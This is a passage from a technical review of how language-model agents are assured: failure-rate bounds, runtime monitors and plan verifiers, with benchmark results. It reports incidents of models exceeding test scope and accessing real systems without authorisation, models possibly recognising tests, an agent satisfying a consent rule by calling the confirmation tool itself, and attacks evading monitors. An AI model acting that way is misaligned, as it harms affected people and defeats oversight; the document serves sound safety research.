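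Cases of a kind the tests never included weaken the bound more. If they make up a fraction *q* of the cases in use, the agent might fail in all of them, and the bound becomes about 3/*n* + *q*. For example, if one request in 1,000 concerns a new type of ticket, the bound rises from one failure in a million to about one in 1,000, and further tests with the old tickets would hardly reduce it. An attacker who searches for inputs that make the agent fail causes a similar problem, because those inputs may be common in an attack even if they almost never occur in a random sample.

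The trials may also be less independent than they look. A tester could generate three million conversations by making small changes to 1,000 scripts. If all the versions of a script succeed or fail together, there are only 1,000 independent trials, and the bound is 0.3%.

In *A Three-Layer Probabilistic Assume-Guarantee Architecture Is Structurally Required*, Bensalem, Dong and colleagues (2026) list estimating bounds from dependent records and the effect of changing conditions after deployment as unsolved problems for language-model agents. They argue that testing alone cannot give systematic assurance, because nobody can list every possible failure in advance. This goes slightly too far as an objection to counting failures, since a tester can count a failure nobody predicted, provided the tester recognises it and the sample includes the conditions that cause it.

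Updates also introduce change. Strictly, a new version of the agent is a new system, so trials of the old version can't establish with certainty how it will behave. Developers can rerun the tests, which is practical for a few thousand conversations but much harder for millions of miles of driving.

### What driverless fleets can show

Driverless cars suit this method well because they repeat a similar task over millions of miles and can be compared with human drivers. In 2016, Nidhi Kalra and Susan Paddock of the RAND Corporation calculated that a fleet would have to drive 275 million miles without a death to show, with 95% confidence, that it was at least as safe as American drivers, who were involved in about 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. The 3/*n* rule gives the same figure.

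Less serious crashes are more common, so they give useful results sooner. In a 2025 study, researchers mostly from Waymo compared crashes involving the company's cars with estimates for human drivers in the same areas. Over 56.7 million miles without a human driver up to January 2025, Waymo's cars were in 85% fewer crashes with serious or fatal injuries and 92% fewer crashes that injured pedestrians.

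These are strong results for a system that relies heavily on machine learning, and no proof about a hand-written agent offers anything comparable. But they do not establish the death rate. Even a record with no deaths over 56.7 million miles would be consistent with a rate of 5.3 per 100 million miles, about five times the figure for human drivers. The estimates for human drivers also need adjusting, because drivers do not report every minor crash. The fleet drove mainly in a few warm American cities, so the figures are weaker evidence about driving in snow. Waymo updated its software during the period, so the record combines the performance of several versions.

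### Predicting trouble from past runs

A count gives an average over many runs, but an operator cannot use it to tell whether the current run is becoming dangerous. *ProbGuard* (2025) describes a monitor that tries to predict this. The developers first record many runs of an agent and reduce each moment to a symbolic state, such as "booking open, identity not checked". From the recorded transitions they learn a Markov chain, which gives the probability of each next state from the current one. During use, the monitor calculates the probability that the rest of the run will stay safe, and intervenes if that probability falls below a threshold the user has chosen.

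For example, suppose an airline's agent must not change a booking before it checks the customer's identity. The recorded runs give these probabilities:

| Current state | What happens next | Probability of staying safe |
|---|---|---|
| Identity checked | The agent completes the task safely | 100% |
| Booking open, identity not checked | 70%: checks identity; 30%: changes the booking without a check | 70% |
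| Conversation started | 90%: checks identity; 10%: opens the booking without a check | 97% |

The last figure is 0.9 × 100% + 0.1 × 70%. With a threshold of 90%, the monitor lets the conversation start but intervenes when the agent opens the booking without a check, before the agent breaks the rule. Systems that enforce written rules usually act on the proposed step itself.

The probabilities are estimates, so *ProbGuard* analyzes how far the learned model may differ from the true one. Hoeffding's inequality, a standard statistical bound, shows how the margin of error depends on the amount of data. If the developers have seen the agent with a booking open and no identity check 1,000 times, their estimate of 30% is within about four percentage points of the true value with 95% confidence. After only 100 such cases, the margin is about 14 points. Dangerous states are often rare, so developers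 may have the least data on the states where accurate estimates matter most.

This method makes no assumption about how the agent chooses its actions, so it suits language models. But it depends on the symbolic states. If they leave out whether the customer has consented, the monitor gives the same prediction with and without consent. A change in the agent or its customers can also make the learned probabilities wrong, for the same reasons that it weakens the 3/*n* bound.

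### Why developers say their language models are safe enough

Failure rates for language-model agents depend heavily on the test conditions. The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) asked Anthropic's model Claude Mythos 5 to retrieve protected data from a simulated network. The testers had deliberately given it internet access, and the safeguards against cyberattacks that Anthropic uses for its general releases were off. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that the model went beyond the intended scope of the test in nine of 43 runs (21%), affecting real people and organisations. Because of the test conditions, this rate is not an estimate of how often the model would do this for an ordinary customer.

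Even a large search of transcripts can miss a serious incident. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) reports four other cases in which its models gained unauthorised access to real systems. All four occurred in tests from one outside partner, where a configuration error had connected the models to the internet although they had been told they had no access. An initial search of about 141,000 transcripts found three of the cases. The fourth was in a group of transcripts that the search had missed, which also involved internet access, and a later search of that group found it. Anthropic then searched about 481 million transcripts and found no others of similar severity.

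Four in 481 million would be a misleading failure rate because many of those transcripts came from tests unrelated to cyberattacks. The missed incident also shows that a clean record depends on how well the search detects failures. If a search detects only half of them, finding none gives an upper bound on the failure rate of 6/*n* rather than 3/*n*.

Counting is even less help with catastrophes, which developers must prevent before there is anything to count. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, therefore makes an argument from several kinds of evidence. One part concerns misalignment, meaning that a model pursues aims its developers did not intend. Anthropic argues that:

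- its models are unlikely to be hiding strong capabilities;
- severe misalignment that affects a model's behaviour generally, and that nobody has noticed, is very unlikely;
- harm from misalignment that appears only in certain contexts is likely to be low;
- monitoring and other safeguards are likely to prevent much of the remaining harm.

The evidence for the second claim includes experience with earlier models, experiments with training processes designed to cause problems, and tests of the current models. Anthropic acknowledges that its models may recognise tests more often than it believes. In statistical terms, this is a severe case of changed inputs. If a model behaves differently whenever it recognises a test, millions of trials without a failure may be weak evidence of how it behaves elsewhere.

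METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, reviewed this part of the report in October 2026. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) agreed that the risk of catastrophic harm was probably low, but mainly because the models' capabilities were limited and less because of Anthropic's safeguards and training. They judged the report "far from adequate" for confidently ruling out misalignment, and they were not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk. Examples that Anthropic withheld from the public version led them to think its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

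Jurkovic and colleagues describe their review as relatively lightweight, and they worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic could have vetoed publication or redacted the text, though it made no redactions. Still, their conclusion is a serious problem for relying on measurement alone. If a model is safe mainly because it cannot do enough damage, the case for its safety has to be made again each time its capabilities improve.

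That may happen soon. METR had much greater access to Anthropic's data for its separate *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), which considered the danger that AI could speed up AI research. METR agreed that catastrophic risk from the models Anthropic had on 15 July was low, but thought the models might already have crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold.

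## Enforcing written rules on a language model's actions

A hybrid approach avoids some of the work of reassessing each new model. It leaves the model unverified and places a small program, called a monitor, between the model and its tools. The monitor compares each proposed action with written rules and blocks any action that would break one. The proof is about the monitor, so it still holds when the model is replaced.

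### Earlier designs in control engineering

In the 1990s, Lui Sha and colleagues at Carnegie Mellon University developed Simplex, in which a simple controller backs up a complex one. The complex controller normally runs the machine because it performs better. A decision module watches the machine's state and gives control to the simple controller before the machine reaches a state from which the simple one could not recover. Engineers verify the simple controller and the decision module but can leave the complex controller unverified. One of Sha's examples is the Boeing 777, whose backup controller used control laws from the older 747.

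Aerospace engineers call this pattern runtime assurance. In the F-16 fighter's automatic ground-collision avoidance system, the pilot is the unverified controller. The system predicts the aircraft's path over a terrain map, and if the aircraft is about to hit the ground, the system rolls it upright and pulls up.

In 2018, Mohammed Alshiekh and colleagues applied a similar idea to reinforcement learning and called the protective program a shield. An engineer writes a safety rule in temporal logic and supplies a simplified model of the environment. An algorithm then treats the agent and the environment as opponents in a game and finds the actions that leave the environment unable to force a violation. The shield either offers the learner only those actions or replaces an unsafe choice with a safe one. Safe-ROS, the nuclear-store system, has much the same design, in which a verified Gwendolen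 agent can stop a robot driven by unverified software.

### The transfer result

Suppose an airline's rule is that its agent must check a customer's identity before changing a booking. Write τ for the sequence of actions the agent has carried out so far, *a* for the action the model proposes next, and τ·*a* for the sequence with *a* added. Five conditions together guarantee that no run breaks the rule:

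1. Complete mediation: no action takes effect unless the monitor allows it.
2. A correct monitor: if it allows *a* after τ, then τ·*a* does not break the rule.
3. A safety property: any violation of the rule happens at an identifiable point in the run.
4. Trusted records: the monitor can decide whether τ·*a* breaks the rule from accurate records that the model cannot falsify.
5. Safe refusal: if τ has not broken the rule, refusing *a* and doing nothing does not break it either.

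The proof is by induction on the number of proposals. Before the first proposal the agent has done nothing, so it has not broken the rule. Suppose that after *k* proposals the agent's sequence of actions τ has not broken the rule, and the model proposes *a*. If the monitor allows *a*, the sequence becomes τ·*a*, which does not break the rule because the monitor is correct and its records are accurate. If the monitor refuses, complete mediation means that *a* has no effect, and safe refusal means that the rule still holds. Either way the rule holds after *k* + 1 proposals, and so after any finite number. It also holds on an endless run, because a run that breaks a safety property must do so at some finite point.

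This argument holds however the model chose *a*, whether it is helpful, confused or under an attacker's control. Kamath, Zhang and colleagues (2025) prove a result of this form for their system, Agent-C, in *Enforcing Temporal Constraints for LLM Agents*. They show that each tool call Agent-C allows keeps the run within the rules, then extend this to whole runs by induction.

### What fails without each condition

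Complete mediation is hard to achieve when the agent has a terminal. The script run by `python report.py` may send a file to an outside server, and a monitor that reads only the command would miss the transfer. In *ActGov*, Zhang, Peng and colleagues (2026) explicitly assume complete mediation, meaning that no action has an external effect until their monitor has checked it. Whoever deploys such a monitor has to ensure this, for instance by giving the agent no passwords of its own.

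The monitor may also contain a mistake. *AI Agents, Conversations, and Information Flow* (Garby, Gordon and Sands, 2026) describes one in CaMeL, an earlier system that tracks secret data through programs written by a language model. Suppose a program sets a public variable to "rich" and changes it to "not rich" only if a secret bank balance is low. CaMeL marks the variable as secret only when the program makes that change. If the balance is high, the variable stays public, and the agent can email "rich" to an attacker.

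Enforcement can fail more subtly when the records that a rule relies on are wrong. ActGov uses a solver to check its policies before deployment, but a language model fills in some of the records those policies refer to, such as whether a value came from an untrusted source. If the model gets this wrong, a correct policy can approve a forbidden action. Kamath and colleagues gave their test agents a tool called `action_confirmed`, which records that the customer has agreed to a change. The agent calls this tool itself, so it could satisfy the rule without asking the customer.

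Accurate records can also go out of date between the check and the action. Sterling (2026), in *Provably Auditable and Safe LLM Agents from Human-Authored Ontologies*, gives the example of two agents that share a budget of $100,000. One is about to spend $45,000 and the other $60,000. If each checks the budget before the other has paid, both will pay and overspend the budget by $5,000. Agent-C's proof excludes this case by assuming that no other process changes the data its tools use.

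### When refusing is dangerous

If a monitor for VEC123, the simulated aircraft, only rejected a bad avoidance route from the Planner, the aircraft would keep flying towards the intruder. The monitor also needs a fallback, such as a standard turn that engineers have already verified, and it has to switch to that fallback early enough for it to work.

The induction must then assume more than that the agent has not broken the rule yet. It must assume that the machine is in *R*, the set of states from which the fallback can keep it safe. The monitor allows an action only if the machine will stay safe until the next check and be in *R* at that check. Otherwise the fallback takes over.

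For example, take a robot that drives towards an obstacle *d* metres away at a constant speed *v*. It can brake at a rate *b*, and the monitor checks it every *T* seconds. The robot may drive on only if

*vT* + *v*²/(2*b*) ≤ *d*

The first term is the distance the robot covers before the next check, and the second is its braking distance. At 2 metres per second, with brakes that slow the robot by 2 metres per second every second and a check every half second, each term is 1 metre. If the obstacle is 2.5 metres away, the monitor lets the robot continue. At the next check only 1.5 metres remain, so the monitor applies the brakes and the robot stops half a metre short. If a wet floor halved the braking rate, the robot would need 2 metres to stop and would hit the obstacle. The fallback therefore relies on the physical assumptions that researchers try to keep separate in proofs about BDI agents.

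Refusal is usually safer for software agents, since an airline's agent that declines to change a booking leaves the booking as it was. But if an agent cancels one flight and the monitor then refuses the replacement, the customer could be stranded even if the agent broke no rule about either action.

### Why a monitor that only blocks cannot finish a task

A monitor that refused every action would satisfy the airline's identity rule. But a monitor that can only block actions the model proposes cannot guarantee a liveness property. If the model never proposes a refund, for example, blocking its other actions will not produce one.

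Agent-C cannot force a model to take an action that a rule requires. For example, a developer can write a rule that the agent must close a file after opening it. Agent-C allows an action as long as some possible continuation would still satisfy the rule. If the model stops without closing the file, Agent-C can only end the run with an error, and its theorem about complete runs covers only runs that end without an error.

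Adding a deadline turns "the customer eventually gets a refund" into a safety property. But once the deadline arrives, doing nothing breaks the rule, so refusal is no longer safe. The monitor would need a fallback that issues the refund itself, and someone would have to write that part of the agent's job by hand. AJPF had the agent's plans to examine, so it could prove that the satellite's agent would eventually intend to return to its path, but a monitor has no such plans to use.

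### Trigger, check and response

Wang, Poskitt and Sun (2025), in *AgentSpec*, describe a small language for rules with three parts. Their example for an agent that makes payments amounts to:

`trigger: transfer money; check: recipient is not family; enforce: ask the user`

These rules resemble BDI plans in form, with an event, a guard and something to do. But a BDI agent can act only through its plans, whereas here the language model generates the actions to attempt and the rules restrict them.

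AgentSpec can respond to a violation by stopping the agent, letting the user decide, prompting the model to revise its action, or carrying out a predefined action. The transfer result applies directly to stopping. If the user decides, the guarantee depends on the user's judgement, and if the model revises its action, the monitor has to check the new action too.

The AgentSpec paper reports tests on three kinds of agent. The coding agent received 750 risky instructions in 25 categories, and the paper reports that the rules caught over 90% of unsafe programs. Its table shows that the agent tried to run 422 programs and the rules flagged 333 of them, or 79%. The share rises to 91% without two categories in which the agent's code did not contain the intended flaw. For side-channel weaknesses, the rules flagged only 3 of 25 programs. They also flagged 58 programs that its authors judged harmless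 on inspection.

Without the rules, a simulated household robot followed dangerous instructions in nine of ten hazard categories, in up to 79% of cases. With the rules, it followed none, while its success on safe tasks fell only from 58.6% to 54.3%. One rule lets the robot pour liquid only onto things listed as safe to get wet, such as houseplants.

The rules for the driving software Apollo adjust how the car drives. For example, if another vehicle comes within 10 metres, one rule resets the distances the car keeps when following, yielding and overtaking. With the rules in place, the car complied in all eight scenarios where it had previously broken a traffic law, crashed or got stuck. This fallback was tested but not verified, since nobody proved that these distances prevent a collision.

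Wang and colleagues wrote the coding agent's rules from detailed descriptions of the risks in the test. The results show that the language can express rules against known hazards, but they are much weaker evidence about hazards nobody has described.

### Solving constraints as the model writes

Some of the rules an airline or shop needs involve more than a single action. Agent-C lets a developer require that the agent find the customer's account before opening an order, and that the order belong to that customer. It translates the rules, the run so far and the proposed tool call into logical formulas, and allows the call only if a solver, Z3, finds that they can all be true together.

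With an open-weight model, Agent-C intervenes while the model generates text. The model writes a tool's name and then its arguments. If the solver rejects the finished call, Agent-C rewinds to the tool's name and the model tries again. Companies that sell access to closed models such as GPT-5 do not expose the probabilities this requires, so Agent-C lets those models write a whole call, checks it, and asks for another if necessary. For one small open model on retail tasks, the safe success rate (the share of tasks completed correctly with no rule broken) was 42.1% with the first method and 36.5% with the second.

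Kamath and colleagues tested the system on τ-bench, a set of simulated customer-service conversations with written company policies. Across all tasks, including some with dishonest customers, GPT-5's conformance (the share of runs in which it broke no rule) rose from 83.7% to 100%. They report that its overall safe success rate rose from 66.1% to 70.6%. With ordinary customers, the results were:

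| Setting | Conformance, GPT-5 alone | Conformance with Agent-C | Safe success, GPT-5 alone | Safe success with Agent-C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Retail, 115 tasks | 91.9% | 100% | 71.0% | 73.6% |
| Airline, 50 tasks | 71.3% | 100% | 38.0% | 42.8% |

The 100% follows from the theorem if the rules are right and the code works. The safe success rates are more informative because they could have fallen. They may have risen partly because GPT-5 got another chance after each rejected call and could find a permitted way to do the job. The gains are small and come from three trials, but they are decent evidence that these rules did not stop GPT-5 from helping customers.

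The rules made more difference with dishonest customers. One customer asked for a refund to a PayPal account instead of the card used for the order. On its own, Claude Sonnet 4.5 attempted the refund even though its instructions forbade it. With Agent-C, it refused and passed the case to a person. Across 17 retail tasks with dishonest customers, Claude carried out the harmful request 29% of the time without Agent-C and never with it.

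Kamath and colleagues also wrote the same policies in AgentSpec's language. With Qwen3-32B, a mid-sized open model, AgentSpec raised conformance on the retail tasks from 38% to 84%, while Agent-C raised it to 100%. They point out that AgentSpec's rules cannot refer to data inside the tools, such as who owns an order. A monitor can enforce only rules that can be written in its language and checked against its records. Agent-C's checks increased the average task time with this model from five and a half minutes to about eight.

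### Machine-checked policies for terminal commands

*Tether* (Sistla, Solko-Breslin and colleagues, 2026) addresses the terminal problem. It runs each command in a disposable copy of the file system, records the operating-system calls the command makes, and holds any outgoing network requests. It then converts these records into 11 kinds of abstract action, such as "copy" and "upload". If the policy allows every action, Tether applies the changes to the real file system and releases the requests. Otherwise it discards both.

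Suppose an agent uploads a harmless report, copies a confidential inventory over it, then runs the same upload command again. Tether allows the first upload and blocks the second because it attaches a sensitivity label to each file and passes the label along when the agent copies data. The same rule works if the agent first moves the inventory through several temporary files.

The researchers wrote the policy in Lean, a programming language with a built-in proof checker. The policy's 24 rules and long lists of exceptions are complicated enough to hide a loophole, so the researchers also stated seven simpler properties. One is that secret data never enters the agent's context, the text the model works from. A language model helped write proofs that the policy guarantees these properties in runs of any length, and Lean checked the proofs.

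These proofs cover only the abstract actions. The software that converts operating-system records into those actions is not verified. It plays the same role as the satellite's converter from pressure readings to "a thruster is broken". It handles ambiguous cases conservatively, so if a script reads one file and then writes another, Tether treats the second as containing data from the first. In early trials, an AI attacker still got past Tether 40% of the time, partly because Tether missed hard links, which give one file two names. After two rounds of fixes, the attacker's success rate was zero.

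Sistla and colleagues replayed recorded runs of coding agents from two benchmarks. They compared Tether with Auto Mode, a monitor for Claude Code in which a language model judges each command:

| Monitor | Attacks blocked | Harmless runs blocked |
|---|---|---|
| Tether | 344 of 344 | 4.7% of 1,590 |
| Auto Mode | 315 of 344 | 9.7% |
| Auto Mode with Tether's policy in its instructions | 307 of 344 | 3.5% |

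The comparison includes only runs in which Tether could trace every action. It leaves out background processes and databases, which Tether can block but not yet follow in detail. It also leaves out attacks that depend on content, such as malicious code in a file the agent has permission to edit. Sistla and colleagues find that 28% of runs in one benchmark and 22% in the other require judging content, which they think no formal monitor can do. They refined the policy using benchmark runs, so it may block more harmless work elsewhere.

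### A guarantee for every program

Some rules about secrets are not safety properties. *Noninterference*, for example, requires that nothing an agent makes public depends on secret data, such as a bank balance. A violation is a difference in what the agent makes public between two runs with the same public data but different balances, so no single run can violate the rule. The transfer result therefore does not apply, and Sistla and colleagues say that Tether cannot precisely guarantee noninterference.

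Garby and colleagues enforce rules through the language in which the agent's program is written. Their language, LLMbda, attaches labels such as "secret" and "untrusted" to every value and to the conversation with the model. If a program takes a branch because of a secret, everything it computes in that branch counts as secret, and it may not add to a public conversation there. This prevents the kind of leak they found in CaMeL. They prove noninterference in Lean for every program in the language, including code that the model writes and runs midway through a task. The theorem applies to the same interpreter that calls the language model, so the proof doesn't rely on a separate description of the software that might differ from it.

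Since a language model's answers are random, the theorem compares probabilities. Let μ and ν be the distributions of publicly visible results from two starting points that differ only in their secrets. If the program always finishes, μ and ν are equal. If it sometimes fails to finish, with probabilities *p* and *q*, then

Δ(μ, ν) ≤ (*p* + *q*)/2

where Δ is the statistical distance, or half the sum of the differences in probability. If the program fails to finish 2% of the time from one starting point and 4% from the other, the distance is at most 0.03.

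Strict labels would block a lot of useful work. An agent that pays a bill has to use details from the bill, which is untrusted. LLMbda therefore includes an `endorse` instruction that relabels untrusted data as trusted. A careful program can limit the risk by endorsing only a choice from a fixed list. If an email's author can influence only which of eight categories the agent picks, the author controls at most three bits of information. Garby and colleagues prove that endorsing data in this way never exposes secrets, but it gives up some protection against malicious instructions.

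With three different models, an agent written in LLMbda resisted all but two of 1,296 attacks on the banking tasks in AgentDojo, a benchmark of attacks that hide instructions in data. About two-thirds of the combinations of task and attack were easy to resist because the attack needed a tool that the agent's plan would never use. In the remaining third, the agent resisted 421 of 423 attacks. In both failures, a customer asked the agent to make a payment described in a file, and the attacker had replaced the file. Banning `endorse` blocked this attack, but it also stopped the agent from doing such tasks for honest customers.

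Without attacks, the agent completed 75% of tasks using GPT-5.2. CaMeL completed 37.5% with the same model when its policy checks were on.

### Agents that propose and a component that decides

Sterling addresses the budget problem with an architecture called Agentic Redux. Each agent sees only part of the shared data and can only propose changes. A single component sees all the data, checks each proposal against rules that must always hold, and makes the change if it would break none of them. With the $100,000 budget, it would approve whichever payment it considered first and refuse the other. Sterling uses the typed lambda calculus, a mathematical model of programming languages, to prove that these rules hold whatever the agents propose. Sterling also proves that every decision goes into a permanent log.

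The rules come from an ontology, a structured description of the things, processes and roles in some area of work. Sterling built ontologies for healthcare billing and for disclosing security flaws. A human expert writes the ontology, and a language model derives the agents' roles, the rules and the code from it. The theorem therefore assumes rules that the expert may not have written. Sterling's definition of safety excludes rules that don't match the real policy, and it allows a human supervisor to approve changes that break a rule.

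### How far the evidence goes

The review by Dantas and colleagues covers AgentSpec and Agent-C but not ActGov, LLMbda, Agentic Redux or Tether. None of the approaches in its 38 studies combines five properties:

- soundness, so that anything it approves really does satisfy the rule;
- completeness, so that it does not miss or wrongly reject cases;
- scalability to long tasks;
- semantic grounding, so that the formal rule means what its author intended;
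- preserved utility, so that the agent can still do its job.

Tether would not change this verdict, since it blocks some harmless runs and cannot judge content.

Dantas and colleagues also rated the certainty of the field's nine main claims, giving seven the lowest rating, "very low", and two "moderate". A very low rating means further studies are likely to produce substantially different figures. Each of these seven claims rests on one or two studies in narrow domains. The review also has weaknesses, since one person did the original screening and a later search found ten relevant papers that the first had missed.

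These ratings apply to measured results, such as how often a monitor prevents harm or how many tasks an agent completes. They do not weaken the induction, which instead needs evidence that its five conditions hold where the agent will work. A monitor that checks one step at a time can guarantee a safety rule over a run of any length. Dantas and colleagues describe the guarantees of runtime monitoring as covering only single steps or short horizons. This is too pessimistic for safety rules but fair for whole tasks, which an agent also has to complete.

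## Verifying the plans a language model writes before they run

A monitor that checks one action at a time may let an airline's agent cancel a flight, then stop the agent from booking the replacement. If the agent had to write out its whole plan first, a verifier could reject the plan before the agent cancelled the original booking.

*SOTERIA* (He, Desai and colleagues, 2026) describes a system in which a language model writes a plan in a small restricted language, and an automatic verifier checks the plan against the company's rules before the agent calls any tool. This system is the closest that language-model agents have come to a BDI plan library, although the model writes a new top-level plan for each request.

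### Tool contracts and rules about traces

Soteria needs two kinds of specification. One is the tool contract, which sets a precondition on the inputs to a single call and a postcondition on its result. For example, a payment tool's contract may require a positive amount and a valid payment method, and guarantee a confirmation number.

A policy rule concerns the whole trace, which is the sequence of tool calls with their inputs and results. One airline rule lets an agent cancel a reservation only after checking that the customer has not already flown part of it. With the names shortened, the formula is

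∀*c*: Cancel. ∃*c*′: NoFlown. *c*′ ≺ *c* ∧ reservation(*c*′) = reservation(*c*) ∧ result(*c*′) = true

Every call that cancels a reservation must come after a call that checked the same reservation and found no flown flights. Other rules restrict where data comes from. For example, a refund amount must derive from a reservation the agent has looked up, so the model cannot invent it.

A language model drafted the contracts and rules from the company's policy document and tool descriptions. He et al. then went through each policy clause by clause, corrected the draft and wrote the missing rules by hand. This took a few hours for each of three benchmarks and produced 24, 33 and 41 rules. They also corrected and added some rules while auditing the results, so the rules were not all final before the tests.

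### The cancellation plan that skips a check

A Soteria plan is a *guarded transition system*, a graph whose nodes are stages of a procedure and whose arrows are steps between them. Each step makes at most one tool call, and may have a guard that must hold before the agent can take it. He and colleagues give an example for the request "Cancel reservation RES123", under a simplified policy that allows cancellation only within 24 hours of booking:

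1. Look up the reservation.
2. Calculate the hours since booking.
3. If the answer is 24 or less, go to step 4. Otherwise refuse and stop.
4. Cancel the reservation.

The verifier works through the plan and keeps track of what must be true at each stage *s*, written Σ(*s*). Passing a guard adds the guard's condition, and calling a tool adds the tool's postcondition. By step 4, for instance, the verifier knows that the booking is at most 24 hours old. It uses Dafny, the same proof tool as Safe-ROS, to make three checks:

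| Check | What must hold | In the cancellation plan |
|---|---|---|
| Preconditions | Σ(*s*) ∧ guard ⇒ the tool's precondition | Each call has valid inputs |
| Progress | Every stage is reachable, and some guard always holds | The hours are either at most 24 or more than 24 |
| Policy | Every complete trace obeys every rule | **Fails**: nothing checks for flown flights |

The progress check would catch a different error. If the model had written "less than 24" for one branch and "more than 24" for the other, neither branch would cover a booking made exactly 24 hours earlier, and the agent would get stuck.

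For the policy check, the verifier adds a log of calls that exists only in the proof. On the path where the plan refuses, the log contains no cancellation, so the rule holds trivially. On the path where it cancels, the log contains no earlier check for flown flights, so the rule fails. Soteria therefore rejects the plan and reports the broken rule to the model.

The model has to add both the missing call and a branch that refuses to cancel when the check returns "false". The rule requires the check to return "true", and if the model added only the call, the verifier would still find a trace where the check returns "false" and the plan cancels anyway.

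The model gets eight retries. If no plan passes every check, Soteria uses the best partly verified one and warns the agent about the rules it could not prove.

To keep plans short, Soteria has a library of sub-plans for standard procedures such as cancellations and refunds. Each sub-plan has its own contract, and Soteria verifies it in advance. For "cancel my reservation and refund me", the model writes a short plan that calls the cancellation and refund sub-plans, and the verifier treats each one as a single tool call. When GPT-5.4-mini could use sub-plans, 65 of its 68 plans passed every check, compared with 38 of 60 when it had to write everything out.

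The proof assumes that the contracts describe the tools correctly. It also requires plans without loops, because the verifier has to work through the stages in order. A plan can apply a step to each item in a list, but it cannot keep checking a flight until a seat becomes free.

### When the model departs from its plan

A language model also carries out the plan and may not follow it, so Soteria offers two modes of execution. In strict mode, the agent can take only the steps that the plan allows at each point. In guided mode, the agent sees the remaining steps as a flowchart but may call any tool, and a monitor blocks calls that would break a contract or rule.

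Suppose the customer also asks about a second reservation, RES456, and the agent tries to look it up just before cancelling the first. Strict mode blocks the lookup because the plan has no such step, while guided mode allows it because it breaks no rule.

Strict mode accepts only fully verified plans and has no separate monitor, so its guarantee depends entirely on the proof about the plan. In guided mode, a monitor enforces the safety rules even if the plan failed verification, for the reasons given in the transfer result.

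A plan can also include actions that a rule requires later, which a monitor that blocks actions cannot supply. For example, one rule says the agent must read a file back after writing it, and the verifier rejects any plan that could finish without doing so. In guided mode, the agent might still stop early. Soteria checks for unmet requirements at the end of the task, when it can detect the omission but not prevent it.

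### Results on 207 tasks

He and colleagues tested guided mode with four models on 50 airline tasks, 114 retail tasks and 43 longer tasks from Toolathlon, a benchmark that includes work with files, documents and a terminal. They compared it with the model alone and with three kinds of guardrail, including AgentSpec. The table shows the safe success rate for Soteria, followed by the rate for the best alternative:

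| Model | Airline | Retail | Toolathlon |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4-mini | 60.0% / 50.0% | 35.1% / 20.2% | 11.6% / 2.3% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 62.0% / 36.0% | 45.6% / 38.6% | 16.3% / 2.3% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 70.0% / 30.0% | 56.1% / 31.6% | 9.3% / 4.7% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 88.0% / 56.0% | 90.4% / 46.5% | 18.6% / 11.6% |

On average, Soteria's rate was 1.7 times that of the best alternative. Its conformance was 100% throughout, as expected when a monitor enforces the rules, while no alternative exceeded 93%.

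The gains in success are better evidence that plans help. Without a plan, Claude Opus 4.6 often gathered the right information on retail tasks but didn't act on it. In one case it made 11 calls and identified the replacement product a customer wanted, then passed the customer to a human instead of making the exchange. It called the expected tool in only 57% of the tasks that required a change when it had no plan, compared with all of them when it used Soteria.

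He and colleagues conclude that safety and utility need not be traded off, but their Toolathlon results do not fully support this. If runs that broke rules also count, Opus completed 30.2% of those tasks on its own and 18.6% with Soteria. Soteria's advantage on airline tasks is also uncertain for the smallest model. The main results come from one attempt per task. Over five runs with GPT-5.4-mini and a smaller planning budget, Soteria averaged 50.8% and AgentSpec 48.0%, with overlapping confidence intervals.

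Another experiment added Soteria's parts one at a time on the airline tasks:

| Version | GPT-5.4-mini: conformance | Safe success | Gemini 3 Flash: conformance | Safe success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unverified plan | 74% | 44% | 54% | 32% |
| With verification | 80% | 46% | 56% | 32% |
| With sub-plans as well | 80% | 50% | 58% | 38% |
| With the monitor as well | 100% | 60% | 100% | 62% |

Verifying the plan made little difference by itself, probably because the agent could ignore it. The monitor made most of the difference. The experiment did not test Soteria's monitor without a plan, so it cannot show how much the plan adds once the monitor is in place.

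Soteria raised the cost of an airline task with Opus from $0.32 to $0.80, because it writes a new plan at each turn of the conversation. Toolathlon tasks need only one plan, and there Soteria lowered the cost from $0.97 to $0.43.

### Soteria's plans beside BDI plans

The two kinds of plan have similar parts, but the parts do different jobs:

| | BDI agent in Gwendolen | Soteria |
|---|---|---|
| What starts a plan | A new goal or belief | A user's request, or a call from another plan |
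| Guard | Decides whether the agent may use a plan | Decides which branch the agent takes within a plan |
| What guards refer to | Beliefs, and possibly goals | Data from the request and earlier steps |
| If several conditions hold | The agent needs a rule for choosing a plan | The order of the "if" and "else" branches decides |
| Smaller tasks | The agent adopts a goal, then selects a plan for it | The plan names a particular sub-plan |
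| News during a task | Can trigger other plans | Reaches the plan only through its own tool calls |
| Who carries out the steps | An interpreter | A language model, within limits |
| What stays fixed | The whole plan library | The rules, contracts and sub-plans |

A Soteria plan is easier to verify than the satellite's agent, largely because new events don't interrupt it. AJPF found bugs in the agent where one event closely followed another, and a plan that runs without interruption has far fewer cases to check. The drawback is that if an airline employee changes the booking after the plan has checked it, the plan will continue with outdated information.

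Soteria's sub-plans are also less flexible than BDI goals. A BDI agent with the goal of getting to the shop can walk or take the bus, depending on its beliefs when it sets out. A Soteria plan names one procedure in advance, which makes the proof simpler because the verifier needs only that procedure's contract.

### Other things to verify before a run

Developers often set the order of an agent's steps and let the language model work only within each step. *Agentproof* (Xavier, Jolly and colleagues, 2026) presents a tool that extracts the resulting workflow graph from four common agent frameworks and checks it. In one example, a developer adds a step that drafts replies to ordinary emails but forgets to connect it to the step that sends them. Tests that used only urgent emails would miss this mistake. The tool finds the dead end and returns the path that leads to it.

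AgentProof makes six such structural checks, which take about a tenth of a second on a graph of 5,000 steps. It can also check that steps follow a required order on every path, for example that a human review follows each draft. It treats every branch as possible, so it may report violations that could never happen. Its basic test for human oversight checks only that the graph contains a human step, but a stricter option requires one on every path to a sensitive tool.

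Xavier and colleagues tested the tool on 18 small workflows they had written themselves, some with deliberate defects. It found structural defects in five, and ten had no human step. These results show that the tool can find known kinds of error, but not how common those errors are in practice. A workflow's graph can also be correct even when what the model writes inside a step is wrong.

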